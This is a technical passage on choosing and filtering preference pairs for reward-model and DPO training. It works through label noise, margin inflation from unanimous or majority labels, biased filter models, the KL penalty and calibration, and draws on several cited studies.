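If this account is right, a developer who can collect only a limited number of labels should prefer pairs that are nearly tied but differ a lot in their features. Shen and colleagues tested this with active learning, in which developers use the current model to help choose the examples that raters label next. Their preferred rule, D-optimality, comes from the statistics of experimental design. It selects the set of pairs whose summed information matrix has the largest determinant, using the current reward model to estimate $p$.

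The determinant is higher when a set of pairs covers different directions. In the vaccine example, two trade-off pairs have more total information than one trade-off pair and one clear pair (4.0 against 2.14), but their determinant is zero because they leave the sum of the weights unknown. One trade-off pair and the clear pair $z = (2,2)$ have a determinant of 0.28. Replacing the clear pair with a less clear one, $z = (1.2, 1.2)$, raises the determinant to 0.44.

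The experiment used prompts from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness datasets and responses from three language models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. In each round, every selection rule picked 125 to 1,000 pairs from about 20,000 candidates. An existing reward model labeled these pairs in place of human raters, and the team then retrained a small reward model on all the labels so far. They measured how well the small model ranked 500 responses to each test prompt, and how good its top choice was.

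The study compared eight selection methods, some of which use only part of the information formula. Entropy sampling picks the pairs with predictions closest to 50/50, regardless of how different the responses are. Another method picks a diverse set of feature differences, regardless of how close the pairs are. A third picks the pairs with the largest predicted margins, as many filters do. D-optimality and a version of it that takes earlier labels into account performed best and were the most stable from run to run. This supports the idea that closeness and feature difference both matter.

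When Shen and colleagues repeated the experiment with comparisons between responses to different prompts, all the methods improved, and entropy sampling improved the most. A likely reason is that responses to different prompts differ more in their features, so a 50/50 pair is less likely to be two near-copies.

The simulated rater had one fixed set of preferences, so the experiment doesn't cover raters who have different tastes or misread the prompt. Shen and colleagues also point out that the method depends on good features. If the last layer doesn't represent accuracy, for example, two responses that differ only in accuracy will look identical. The results are also about which labels to buy. A developer filtering an existing dataset has already paid for the labels, so deleting an uninformative pair saves only some computing time.

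### Why settling a close pair takes so many votes

It may seem odd that near-ties are so informative when their labels are so unreliable. Suppose 55% of raters would prefer the first response and 45% the second. With $n$ votes, the standard error of the first response's share is about $0.5/\sqrt{n}$. For the majority to favor the right response with 95% one-sided confidence, the five-point lead has to equal 1.645 standard errors:

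$$0.05 = 1.645 \times \frac{0.5}{\sqrt{n}} \quad\Rightarrow\quad n \approx 270$$

For a 90/10 pair, three votes give a 97% chance of a correct majority. Preference datasets have far too few votes per pair to reliably show which response most people prefer when the split is 55/45.

But the learner doesn't need to settle each near-tie separately. In the vaccine example, weights of 1.05 for thoroughness and 0.95 for clarity would turn the trade-off pair into a 55/45 pair. The 270 votes that establish which weight is larger could all compare the same two responses, or they could be single votes on 270 prompts where one response is more thorough and the other clearer. The standard error is the same either way, as long as raters make the same trade-off across the prompts. That won't hold exactly, since people probably want more thoroughness in an answer about drug interactions than in one about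 film plots. With enough features, the model can learn the difference, but it will need more votes.

Misranking a 55/45 pair also does little harm. The reward model then favors a response that 45% of raters would choose over one that 55% would choose, and the margin between them is only 0.2. The margin for a 90/10 pair is 2.2, so misranking it is an error eleven times as large.

A small error in the reward model can matter more once a developer trains a language model against it. With the same weights, a response that is ten points more thorough and ten points less clear than another has a margin of 1.0 and wins 73% of votes. If the reward model has the trade-off slightly backwards, reinforcement learning may push the language model far in the wrong direction, to responses where the error matters. The value of learning small trade-offs accurately therefore depends on how far later training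 will move the language model.

### When label errors make near-ties worse than clear pairs

So far, every vote has reflected the Bradley–Terry probability. Now suppose that each label also has a chance $e$ of being flipped by an accident such as a misclick, and that the learner knows this rate. The first response then wins with probability $q = e + (1-2e)p$, and the information about the margin becomes

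$$I_{\text{margin}} = \frac{(1-2e)^2\,[p(1-p)]^2}{q(1-q)}$$

With $e = 0$ this reduces to $p(1-p)$.

| Split without flips | No flips | 20% flips on every pair | 40% flips on the 50/50 pair, 5% on the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| 90/10 | 0.09 | 0.015 | 0.054 |
| 99/1 | 0.01 | 0.0002 | 0.0014 |

Label errors that are equally common on every pair increase the near-tie's advantage. Without errors, the 50/50 pair provides about three times as much information as the 90/10 pair, and with 20% of labels flipped at random, it provides six times as much. This is because a learner learns from a clear pair mostly by seeing how often the worse response wins, and random flips add false upsets that outnumber the real ones. Knowing only that 20% of a dataset's labels are wrong is therefore no reason to remove its near-ties.

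The near-tie loses its advantage when errors are concentrated on close pairs. If the 90/10 pair has a 5% flip rate, the 50/50 pair becomes less informative once its own flip rate passes about 27%. This could easily happen, because a rater who finds two responses hard to separate may stop reading and just pick one. But even with 40% flips, the near-tie carries more information than the 99/1 pair, so a filter that keeps only the most extreme margins would keep the less informative pair.

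All the numbers in the table are positive, so a learner that corrects for known flip rates never gains accuracy by deleting a pair. Heavy random error on near-ties justifies removing them if they take up labels or computing time that could go to better pairs. It may also justify removing them if the learner treats every label as equally reliable, as standard reward-model training and DPO do.

Deng and colleagues give a different argument for keeping large-margin pairs. They assume that the rater or judge adds a random error to the true margin before choosing. For example, if the true margin is 2.2 and the error is +2 or −2 with equal probability, the better response wins 77% of the time instead of 90%, and the learner infers a margin of 1.2. Such errors shrink the estimated weights toward zero. Selecting pairs with large noisy margins favors those with positive errors, which pushes the weights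 back up. Large-margin pairs are also less likely to have reversed labels.

Symmetric labeling errors shrink the reward model's weights, but this shrinkage comes from the clear pairs. When a pair's true margin is zero, these errors leave the vote at 50/50 and add no bias. Selecting pairs with large margins offsets the shrinkage with an opposite bias, but the two may not be the same size. If all the weights shrink by the same proportion, the reward model still ranks every pair of responses the same way.

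Systematic errors are a much stronger reason to filter near-ties. Suppose raters who can't decide pick the longer response 80% of the time. The learner will fit a margin of 1.4 in favor of length on these pairs, and more votes will only make that estimate more precise. On clear pairs, the same raters have a better reason to choose and rely less on length. Removing near-ties would then remove most of the bias toward length, but also any information those pairs held about real trade-offs. Whether filtering is worthwhile depends on how much of the raters' taste for length is a shortcut and how much is a preference the developer wants the model to learn.

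### Theories of keeping easy or hard examples

Several papers on data selection in general examine whether a learner should keep easy or hard examples. Most of their theory concerns linear classifiers, which sum weighted features and assign one of two labels by the sign of the total. An example is hard if its total is near zero. A linear reward model has the same structure, with the feature difference $z$ as the input, so its hard examples are near-ties.

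*Towards a statistical theory of data selection under weak supervision* (Kolossov, Montanari and Tandon, 2023) is the closest match to Bradley–Terry reward models because it covers logistic regression. A learner has many unlabeled examples and a rough "surrogate" model that predicts their labels better than chance, and must choose which ones to label. Kolossov and colleagues prove that when the surrogate is perfect and there are far more examples than weights, the best subset contains the examples with the highest product of $p(1-p)$ and a measure of how large their features are relative to the rest of the subset. These are the same two factors as in the information formula.

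They also prove that, under these conditions, no subset does better than the full dataset if the labels follow the logistic model, because each example adds some information. Their selection rule doesn't use the labels, whereas a filter that removes negative margins does, which introduces its own bias. If the labels don't follow the logistic model, a subset can do better than the full dataset, but they prove only that such cases exist.

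In their simulations of such cases, training on a selected subset often beat training on everything, and favoring hard examples was often best. But the simulated labels were at least as reliable near the boundary as far from it. One set was 95% correct at any distance, and another was 95% correct near the boundary and 70% correct further away. Preference labels are probably less reliable near the boundary, so these results only weakly support favoring near-ties.

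The amount of data matters too. In simulations with about 37 examples per weight, Kolossov and colleagues could discard 60% of the data with almost no loss by tuning how strongly they favored hard or easy examples. With about 2.3 examples per weight, favoring easy examples generally worked better than favoring hard ones.

They then trained a classifier to detect cars in 34,345 street images, each described by 2,048 features. They selected images with probability proportional to $[p(1-p)]^\alpha$, so a higher $\alpha$ favors uncertain images more strongly. Every positive $\alpha$ they tried beat the full dataset as long as they kept at least about 40% of the images. Below 30%, $\alpha = 0.5$ did much better than $\alpha = 2$ or taking only the most uncertain images. A surrogate trained on few images, equal to 4.2% of the training set, was good enough to make the selection. This result is encouraging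 for developers who have only a rough reward model for estimating margins.

Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond neural scaling laws*, found a similar switch between easy and hard examples. In their theory, a "student" learns from random inputs that a "teacher" has labeled without error. The student should keep the easy examples when data are scarce, because they show roughly where the boundary between labels lies, and the hard ones when data are abundant, because they show exactly where it lies. An image classifier trained on subsets of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, showed the same switch. The theory also predicts that keeping a fixed fraction of the hardest examples brings no lasting advantage as the dataset grows. To keep improving faster than it would with random selection, the learner has to discard a larger fraction as the dataset gets larger.

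The theory assumes error-free labels, which matters a lot for near-ties. If a teacher never errs, its label on an example very close to the boundary shows with certainty which side the example is on, so the learner gets a precise constraint. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the label on an equally "hard" 51/49 pair is almost a coin toss, so the learner gets only a noisy measurement. The theory therefore applies better to hard pairs with a reliably correct label, such as the prime-number question, than to near-ties.

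Dohmatob, Pezeshki and Askari-Hemmat (2025), in *Why Less is More (Sometimes)*, allow the labels to be wrong. They distinguish the true boundary, the labeler's boundary, and the boundary the filter uses to judge difficulty. They prove that with abundant data, an excellent filter, and a fixed fraction of examples to keep, it is best to keep the hardest examples if the labeler is also excellent and the easiest if the labeler is poor.

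The labeler's mistakes fall mostly on close cases because its boundary is tilted relative to the true one. Given this geometry, a labeler that is wrong on 10% of examples overall would be wrong on 38% of examples at a distance of 0.1 from the true boundary, but on only 0.1% at a distance of 1, where distances are in standard deviations of the features. These concentrated errors made near-ties lose in the table. They are also systematic, because a tilted boundary puts the wrong weight on some feature. A judge model that gives too much weight to length would make errors of this kind.

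Dohmatob and colleagues also compared keeping only hard examples with keeping everything, in simulations with little or much data and a good or poor labeler. Keeping only hard examples worked better when there was much data and a good labeler, but keeping everything worked best in the other three combinations. A proof that easy examples are the best 20% to keep therefore doesn't justify discarding the other 80%.

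*Hard Way, The Only Way* (Dohmatob, 2026) has the most striking result in favor of hard examples. With $P$ examples and $N$ features, the error of a classifier trained on everything is proportional to $\sqrt{N/P}$. Training on only the $2N$ hardest examples makes the error proportional to $N/P$, which falls much faster as $P$ grows. With 40 features and 40,000 examples, this means keeping 80 examples and discarding 99.8% of the data. The result requires perfect labels and a perfect measure of difficulty. When data is scarce, it is best to keep some fraction of the easiest examples if the measure of difficulty is excellent, and to keep everything if it is clearly imperfect.

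The slow rate for the full dataset also comes partly from the squared loss that Dohmatob uses, which penalizes a prediction for being too far on the correct side. If the label is 1 and the model predicts 3, the loss is 2, and training pulls the prediction back, which distorts the weights. Removing easy examples removes this distortion. Reward models and DPO use the logistic loss, which is only 0.05 for a margin of 3, so easy pairs hardly affect the weights and discarding them probably helps much less.

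It isn't clear whether a typical preference dataset is scarce or abundant under these theories. If a developer trains only the last layer of a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters on UltraFeedback's 61,000 pairs, there are about 15 pairs for each of the 4,096 weights. That is close to the 17 images per feature in the car experiment, where favoring uncertain examples helped. If the developer trains all 8 billion parameters, there are over 100,000 parameters for every pair, which looks like extreme scarcity and would favor easy examples. The effective ratio is probably somewhere in between, because the model has already learned useful features from its earlier training and needs to adjust only some of them.

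## How does discarding pairs change what is learned?

A reward model learns from how often raters choose each kind of response. Filtering changes those frequencies in the remaining pairs if the developer decides what to remove based on which response the rater chose, but not if the developer looks only at the prompt and the two responses.

### Selecting on responses and selecting on labels

Suppose the first response in a pair wins with probability $p$. Let $s_1$ be the chance that the pair survives the filter if its label favors the first response, and $s_2$ the chance if its label favors the second. Among the surviving labels, the log-odds in favor of the first response are

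$$\log\frac{p\,s_1}{(1-p)\,s_2} = r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2) + \log\frac{s_1}{s_2}$$

The filter adds a bias of $\log(s_1/s_2)$ to the true margin, where $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the probabilities of keeping a pair when its label favors the first or the second response. If the filter ignores the label, $s_1 = s_2$ and the bias is zero. For example, if a developer deletes all the 60/40 pairs without regard to their labels, the labels on the remaining 90/10 pairs still split 90/10. The estimated weights are less precise because there are fewer labels, but they approach the correct values as the data grow.

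Discarding pairs can change the weights a reward model learns if the Bradley–Terry model or its features are wrong. Suppose the reward model adds the same reward for every extra word, but raters stop caring about length after 300 words. The weight on length is then a compromise between what length is worth in short responses and in long ones, so it depends on which pairs are kept.

The table applies the formula to a pair on which raters split 70/30.

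| Filter | Survival if the label matches the 70% | Survival if the label matches the 30% | Surviving labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large predicted margin, from a model that never saw the label | Same | Same | 70/30 |
| Only strong preferences | 50% | 20% | 85/15 |
| Two more raters must agree | 49% | 9% | 93/7 |
| A model that sides with the 70% must agree | 100% | 0% | 100/0 |
| A model that sides with the 30% must agree | 0% | 100% | 0/100 |

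The survival rates for strong preferences are invented, but they illustrate what happens if majority raters have strong preferences more often than minority raters do.

Some filters depend on the label without appearing to. Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, rank pairs by the absolute difference between two reward-model scores, which doesn't show whether the model agrees with the label. But they train that reward model on the same pairs, so each pair's label affects its own margin. Suppose the rest of the data would give a pair a margin of 1.0, and training on the pair's own label moves the margin by 0.3 towards that label. The margin ends up at 1.3 if the label fits the rest of the data and 0.7 if it doesn't, so a cut-off of 1 removes the pair only if its label conflicts with the rest of the data. Training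 the scorer on one half of the data and filtering the other half would avoid this dependence.

The rating gap has a similar problem because the same ratings determine the label. If a judge model badly overrates one response, the mistake can both reverse the label and widen the gap, which makes the filter more likely to keep the pair.

Lin and colleagues also argue that single labels bias training even without a filter, but the error they describe is random, not a bias. A 70/30 pair should enter the loss with weights of 0.7 and 0.3, whereas a single label puts all the weight on one response. They show that the squared difference between the two losses is smaller when margins are large and consistent, and conclude that such pairs make better training data. Among ten similar 70/30 pairs, however, about seven labels will favor one kind of response and three the other, so the total loss has about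 the right weights.

### Keeping only unanimous pairs

Sun and colleagues explain that the Bradley–Terry probability is usually read as the chance that a rater drawn at random from the population prefers the first response. If $k$ such raters vote independently, they all choose the first response with probability $p^k$ and all choose the second with probability $(1-p)^k$. Among unanimous pairs, the log-odds are therefore

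$$\log\frac{p^k}{(1-p)^k} = k\,\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

Keeping only pairs on which all $k$ raters agree multiplies every margin by $k$. With a 70/30 split and three raters, $0.7^3 + 0.3^3 = 37\%$ of pairs survive, and 93% of those favor the majority's response. The reward model therefore learns a margin of 2.54 instead of the true 0.85. With five raters, 17% of pairs survive, and almost 99% of those favor the majority's response.

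The labels in HelpSteer2-Preference should show this inflation for pairs with three raters. The inflation should be weaker for pairs with four or five raters, because one dissenting vote doesn't always remove those pairs.

Multiplying every margin by the same number $k$ doesn't change which response scores higher, and a developer who knows $k$ can divide the scores by it. But deleting votes still loses information about the margin. For a 70/30 pair, the unanimous labels provide only about 36% of the information that all three votes would.

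Majority votes inflate margins too, though less. Cheng, Asi and Duchi (2022) analyze logistic regression on examples with $m$ votes each in *How many labelers do you have?* A learner that uses every vote recovers the direction and length of the true weights. If the features are normally distributed, a learner that uses only the majority label still finds the right direction, but the length of its weights grows in proportion to $\sqrt{m}$, so quadrupling the number of raters roughly doubles every margin.

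Cheng and colleagues also prove that a learner can't recover the true length from majority labels alone without knowing how many people voted and how margins translate into votes. This is a problem for anyone who downloads a dataset with one cleaned label per pair. A 93/7 split in the labels could come from single raters with a strong preference or from unanimous trios drawn from a population split 70/30.

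Their results don't all favor using every vote. If the learner has the wrong formula for turning margins into votes, adding raters eventually stops improving the estimate of the direction that uses every vote, while the majority-vote estimate keeps improving slowly. Cleaning labels may therefore be sensible when a developer has no good model of how raters make mistakes.

Whether inflation is an error also depends on what the score should predict. The number of days in February 2028 has a right answer. If each rater independently gets it right 70% of the time, a unanimous trio is right 93% of the time, and the developer wants the second number. *To Aggregate or Not?* (2022) finds that combining votes greatly reduces labeling errors when individual raters make few errors. For example, if each rater is wrong 20% of the time, a majority of three is wrong 10% of the time and a unanimous trio 1.5%.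 But for the friend's bad novel, where 30% of raters might want tact, a score of 93% for candor overstates how many people want it.

Whether the vote share is well calibrated depends on what it is used to estimate. *On the Calibration of Crowdsourcing Aggregators* (2026) finds that majority vote is underconfident. If ten raters who are each right 70% of the time split 7–3, the vote share gives 70% confidence, but the majority is right 97% of the time. The vote share underestimates the probability that the majority is right, even though it is a fair estimate of how many raters hold that view.

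### Dropping the labels that a model disputes

Suppose raters compare a concise and a detailed response on 100 similar prompts and choose the concise one 60 times. A filter model scores the concise response higher every time. If the developer drops every label that disagrees with the filter model's scores, 60 pairs remain, and all of them favor the concise response. The average loss on these pairs is 0.51 at a margin of 0.41, which matches the original 60-40 split, and 0.007 at a margin of 5. The loss keeps falling as the margin grows, so no finite margin is best. The reward model's final margin then depends on when training stops and on any penalty for large weights, not on how the raters split.

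If the filter model had scored the detailed responses higher, 40 pairs would remain and the new reward model would learn the opposite of what most raters wanted. Either way, every surviving label matches the filter model's ranking, and the raters' votes affect only which pairs survive. Dropping a label only when the filter model scores the rejected response much higher than the chosen one would limit this effect to pairs with a large score difference.

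The new model therefore inherits the filter model's biases. *CHARM* (2025) reviews evidence that models used as evaluators can favor long responses, and that judge models can favor text that they or closely related models wrote. Suppose two responses are equally good, raters split 50/50, and the filter model scores the longer one slightly higher. The filter keeps only the half of the labels that favor the longer response, so the new model learns a preference for length that the raters didn't have. If the developer filters the test data the same way, the new model will appear highly accurate.

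A simulation in *ABC-Align* (2026) can be used to estimate how much a biased filter could distort what is learned. The true reward is a weighted sum of 20 features, and a biased "teacher" uses the same weights plus $\mu$ times a random vector of length 1. *ABC-Align* uses the teacher to label pairs, but a developer could also use such a model as a filter. The true weights have a length of about 4.5, so if the random vector is at right angles to them, the teacher ranks about 7% of pairs wrongly at $\mu = 1$ and 25% at $\mu = 4.5$. After the developer drops every label that conflicts with the teacher's ranking, the teacher's weights fit all the remaining labels, but the true weights don't. Collecting more data and filtering it the same way would bring the new model closer to the teacher's weights rather than the true ones.

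### Reward scale and the KL penalty

When developers train a language model $\pi$ against a reward model, they usually maximize

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\text{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The KL divergence measures how far the language model has moved from the reference model. The best solution gives each response a probability proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. Only the ratio $r/\beta$ matters, so a reward scale three times too large has the same effect as a KL penalty three times too weak. For example, if $\beta = 1$ and two responses are equally likely under the reference model, the trained model splits its probability between them 70/30 with the true margin of 0.85 and 93/7 with the inflated margin of 2.54.

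The same happens in DPO. At $\beta = 0.1$, fitting labels that split 70/30 requires the log-probability of the chosen response to rise by 8.5 relative to the rejected one, while fitting labels from unanimous trios requires a relative rise of 25.

Developers who choose $\beta$ by trial and error may correct for uniformly inflated reward margins without knowing it, but no value of $\beta$ corrects margins that are inflated unevenly. Suppose a dataset keeps safety pairs only if three raters agreed, but has one rater for each helpfulness pair. The reward model will learn safety margins that are three times too large relative to the helpfulness margins, and the language model will probably give up too much helpfulness for small gains in safety.

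Inflation also hides minority preferences. In the 70/30 case, the minority's share of the labels falls to 7%, so developers have less evidence that it would help for the model to vary its answers or ask users what they prefer. In an example from *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences* (2023), a model trained on the pooled votes of two people with opposite tastes in coffee temperature learns to serve both lukewarm coffee. Dropping every pair on which the two disagreed would also remove the evidence that their tastes differ.

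### When does inflation cancel shrinkage?

Deng and colleagues argue that this inflation corrects for random errors in the labeler's margins, which shrink the learned weights. Their proof relies on the logistic curve flattening as the margin grows. An error that lowers a positive margin therefore reduces the win rate more than an equal upward error raises it. The proof requires errors that are small relative to the margin. When the errors are much larger than the margins, the labels are essentially random and the best weights are close to zero.

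Deng and colleagues don't show when the inflation and the shrinkage are equal. The simplest way to check is with the model of careless raters in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025), which multiplies each margin by a commitment level $\theta$, from 0 for random clicking to 1 for an ideal rater. If the developer keeps only pairs on which $k$ such raters agree, the learned weights are $k\theta$ times the true ones. With three raters, the effects cancel exactly at $\theta = 1/3$, where a pair that ideal raters would split 90/10 is split about 68/32. If the raters are more careful than that, the learned weights are too large.

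If labels are flipped at random instead, no single error rate makes the effects cancel on every pair. The table shows the learned margins when 20% of individual votes are flipped.

| Split without errors | True margin | Learned from single votes | Learned from unanimous trios |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60/40 | 0.41 | 0.24 | 0.72 |
| 70/30 | 0.85 | 0.49 | 1.47 |
| 90/10 | 2.20 | 1.05 | 3.14 |
| 99/1 | 4.60 | 1.35 | 4.05 |

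With the filter, the learned margin is too large on every pair except the clearest, where it is slightly too small. On near-ties, the filter's inflation and the shrinkage from flipped labels would cancel at a flip rate of about a third. The filter also can't restore the relative sizes of the margins. The true margin of the 99/1 pair is 11 times that of the 60/40 pair, but the learned margin is less than six times as large with or without the filter.

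The filter that Deng and colleagues use in practice excludes pairs with negative margins, so it removes labels that contradict a model's ranking. No level of random error cancels the inflation this causes, because a larger margin always lowers the loss. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that scaling up the weights keeps lowering the loss when a model can fit every label, and they recommend regularization or stopping early. A filter that didn't use the label or share the labeler's errors would cause no inflation, so the shrinkage would remain.

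Correcting a uniform shrinkage of the rewards doesn't require a filter, since lowering $\beta$ has the same effect as scaling the rewards up. Any benefit of filtering that a developer can't get by tuning $\beta$ must come from something else, such as removing reversed labels.

Deng and colleagues also found that combining selected pairs with a very low $\beta$ can badly degrade a model. They trained two models on the 6,000 UltraFeedback pairs with the largest margins at $\beta = 0.01$. The models answered most questions normally but sometimes produced repeated or chaotic text, and their win rates fell by more than 10 points. For one of them, a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, the log-probability of chosen responses fell from −400 to −1,400 and that of rejected responses from −600 to −4,600. Those changes correspond to an implicit margin of about 30, far larger than any preference raters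 could express. Lowering the learning rate or stopping after one pass through the data avoided the problem. The low $\beta$ is probably the main cause, but large-margin pairs also do little to limit the growth of the implicit margin because few of their labels conflict.

### Calibration after filtering

A reward model is calibrated if, when it gives a response a 70% chance of winning, raters prefer that response 70% of the time. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, recommends testing reward models for calibration as well as accuracy. Accuracy can't reveal uniformly inflated confidence, because the rankings stay the same. A calibration test will also fail to detect it if the developer has removed disputed pairs from the test set, because a model that predicts 93/7 looks perfectly calibrated when the remaining labels split 93/7.

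Cheng and colleagues measured calibration on a dataset of 108 photographs of two similar species of blue bird. Each photograph has labels from 39 crowd workers. The researchers trained one classifier on every vote and another on majority labels, then compared each classifier's predicted log-odds for held-out images with the log-odds of the workers' votes. The classifier trained on every vote was better calibrated and more accurate.

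They also used 10,000 small photographs with about 50 labels each. More than 80% of these images had unanimous labels, and the two methods performed almost equally on the full set, but using every vote helped on the 441 images where at most 90% of the labels agreed. Preference data probably resemble this harder subset, since raters often agree on only 60% to 75% of pairs.

Zhang and colleagues found a similar effect in reward models, which were more decisive when trained on majority labels than on individual votes. However, they studied combining votes rather than deleting pairs.

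Lin and colleagues report that "calibrated accuracy" rose as they removed more pairs with small margins, while actual accuracy on the test set stayed about the same. Calibrated accuracy is the average probability that the reward model's scores imply, so it doesn't test whether those probabilities are right. Having less data doesn't explain the rise in confidence, because the average fell when they trained on random subsets instead.

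Higher confidence without higher accuracy is consistent with inflation. It could still be an improvement if the original reward model was underconfident, as Deng and colleagues predict for noisy labels in their shrinkage argument. Deciding between these explanations would require comparing the predicted probabilities with several raters' votes on an unfiltered set of pairs.

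## What happens to reward models when these pairs are removed?

Much of the evidence comes from HH-RLHF, a dataset of about 170,000 comparisons in which Anthropic's crowd workers judged how helpful or harmless two responses were. Later work builds on an early study of this question, *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024). It changes the labels of disputed pairs instead of deleting them, but it also tests what reward models learn from pairs with different margins.

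### Ten reward models trained on the same labels

The team held back a tenth of the pairs for validation and trained ten reward models on the rest, shuffling the pairs differently for each model. All ten started from the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. For each pair, the team computed the mean and standard deviation of the ten margins. The mean was negative for about 25% of the training pairs, even though all ten models had trained on those labels.

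In one pair with a mean margin of −5.86, a user asks how to study efficiently for a test. The chosen response is "That's a tough one", and the rejected response is a paragraph of sensible advice. In another pair, with a mean margin of 0.003, the user wants a running routine, and both responses ask what kind. The first label is almost certainly wrong and the second pair is a near-tie, but we can't tell from a few hand-picked examples how common each kind is.

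For a broader check, the team asked GPT-4 to label the validation pairs, then sorted them by mean margin into groups of 500.

| Group of 500 validation pairs | Original labels that match GPT-4's |
|---|---|
| Lowest margins | 16.4% |
| Margins near zero | 54.4% |
| Highest margins | 95.6% |

The ten models hadn't trained on these pairs, so their margins and GPT-4's labels are fairly independent evidence. But the 500 pairs with the lowest margins are only 3% of the validation set, which has about 17,000 pairs. Agreement with GPT-4 rises with the margin, so it must be higher than 16.4% across the whole quarter of pairs with negative margins.

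Training on a pair's label pushes the pair's margin up, so the filter will miss some wrong labels whose margins have become positive. A pair whose margin stays negative even after training is more likely to be mislabeled than a validation pair with the same margin. Using ten models reduces the effect of chance in any one training run, but all ten would probably learn any bias the raters shared.

The standard deviation of the margins was stable in the middle of the range and rose at both ends. A filter that removes pairs with a high standard deviation would therefore remove many pairs with strongly positive margins and keep most near-ties.

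Scoring pairs with a model that wasn't trained on their labels avoids bias toward those labels. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) used an independent reward model to check the labels in several public DPO datasets. In most task categories, its scores conflicted with a non-negligible share of the labels. An independent reward model can also be wrong, so people still need to check these disagreements.

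### Training on one tenth at a time

Wang and colleagues divided the training pairs into ten equal groups by mean margin, trained a new reward model on each group, and tested it on the original validation labels. The models trained on the lowest two groups did worse than guessing, and those trained on the next two groups were right about half the time. The other six groups produced useful models, but the group with the highest margins didn't produce the best one. That model's training loss fell quickly while its validation loss rose, perhaps because a model can use superficial patterns to tell apart the two responses in a very clear pair.

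Performance improved greatly when the team flipped the labels in the lowest two groups. *Reward Modeling Requires Automatic Adjustment Based on Data Quality* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), the peer-reviewed version of the study, describes the result as comparable to training on normal data. The team concludes that these pairs contain useful information and that the wrong labels had misled the model.

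Sorting by signed margin could produce this result even if none of the labels were wrong. Suppose every pair compares a concise response with a detailed one, and 70% of raters prefer the concise one. The ensemble learns a margin of 0.85 in favor of concise responses, so the 30% of labels that favor detailed ones all get a margin of −0.85. A model trained only on that 30% learns to prefer detailed responses and matches 30% of the validation labels. Flipping its training labels raises that to 70%, even though the original labels accurately recorded what those raters preferred.

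The result for the third and fourth groups doesn't show that near-ties are useless either. As in the earlier vaccine example, a model trained only on pairs that trade thoroughness against clarity would do no better than chance on a pair where one response is better on both. Adding those same pairs to some clear ones would make the model's weights more accurate.

To measure what a group contributes, a developer would have to train on everything except that group and compare the result with training on everything except a random tenth. The closest experiments by Wang and colleagues used growing training sets. When they started with the lowest margins and added higher ones, the model needed a substantial amount of good data to overcome the effect of the lowest groups. When they started with the highest margins, validation accuracy didn't decline during training as long as the set excluded the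 pairs they considered mislabelled. These results support removing or correcting the pairs with the most negative margins, but they provide much less evidence about pairs with margins near zero.

For *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a series of reward models, people judged random samples of pairs whose labels a filter had kept or flipped. When an older reward model, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, did the filtering, they agreed with 69% of the kept labels and 57% of the flipped ones. With the project's own filter, which combines two reward models, they agreed with 86% and 92%. So a filter can identify reversed labels well, but a well-regarded reward model may not be enough. Deng and colleagues computed their margins with a version of the older model. If only 57% of the labels it would flip are wrong, a developer who deletes all those pairs loses 43 good labels for every 57 bad ones.

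### Which validation labels to trust

For their main comparison, Wang and colleagues trained several reward models on the full dataset. One used the original labels, another used flipped labels for the lowest-margin pairs, and a third used soft labels, which treat a disputed label as only partly right. They tested each model on three validation sets: the original set, the same pairs with GPT-4's labels, and only the pairs on which GPT-4 agreed with the original label.

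The model trained on the original labels reached a higher peak than the models trained on flipped or soft labels on the original validation set, but not on the other two sets. Wang and colleagues conclude that its advantage came from fitting noise.

Random noise can't explain the advantage, though. Memorizing misclicks in the training set doesn't help a model predict the validation labels, because the misclicks there fall on different pairs. A model that predicts held-out labels better must have learned something the raters do consistently and GPT-4 doesn't. That could be a shortcut, such as picking the more confident answer, or a preference GPT-4 doesn't share.

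In HelpSteer2-Preference, Wang and colleagues at Nvidia found that raters tended to favor whichever response came second, especially when they rated one response only "slightly better". A reward model is unlikely to learn this bias, because it scores each response separately, without information about the order. For the reward model, the bias is therefore similar to random error.

If the developer wants to predict the crowd workers' preferences, the original validation set is the right test, and flipping labels made the model slightly worse. If GPT-4 applies the intended standard more reliably than the crowd workers did, flipping helped. The experiment can't settle whether the model improved, because scoring it on either validation set assumes that set's labels are correct.

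The set of pairs on which both sources agree usually favors the more consistent source. Suppose 100 validation pairs compare a concise response with a detailed one. If the raters choose the concise response 60 times and GPT-4 always chooses the detailed one, they agree on only 40 pairs, and the detailed response wins in all of them.

| Validation set | Pairs | Accuracy of a model that prefers concise responses | Accuracy of a model that prefers detailed responses |
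|---|---|---|---|
| Original labels | 100 | 60% | 40% |
| GPT-4's labels | 100 | 0% | 100% |
| Pairs on which both agree | 40 | 0% | 100% |

The model that prefers concise responses matches what most raters want more closely, but it gets every remaining pair wrong. Removing the disputed pairs from the validation set therefore removed all the evidence in its favor.

Filtered validation sets also make accuracy hard to compare between studies. In HH-RLHF, Anthropic's researchers agreed with its crowd workers on about 63% of pairs. If both groups vote like random members of one population, a perfect reward model can match at most about 75% of individual votes. It reaches that limit if every pair splits voters 75.5/24.5, which gives 63% agreement, and the limit is lower if the split varies across pairs. The models in this comparison matched roughly 66% to 71% of the original labels and about 80%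 of the labels that GPT-4 endorsed. The 80% figure is higher because those pairs are easier to predict, so it doesn't show that the reward model is better.

Wang and colleagues also divided the validation set into 20 segments by mean margin. The training methods differed mainly on segments with margins near zero or below, where the labels are least reliable. This breakdown is useful because a gain on clear pairs could offset a loss on close ones in overall accuracy. But with only one vote per pair, it can't show whether a model that matches fewer labels on close pairs has become worse at judging them or has stopped reproducing labeling errors.

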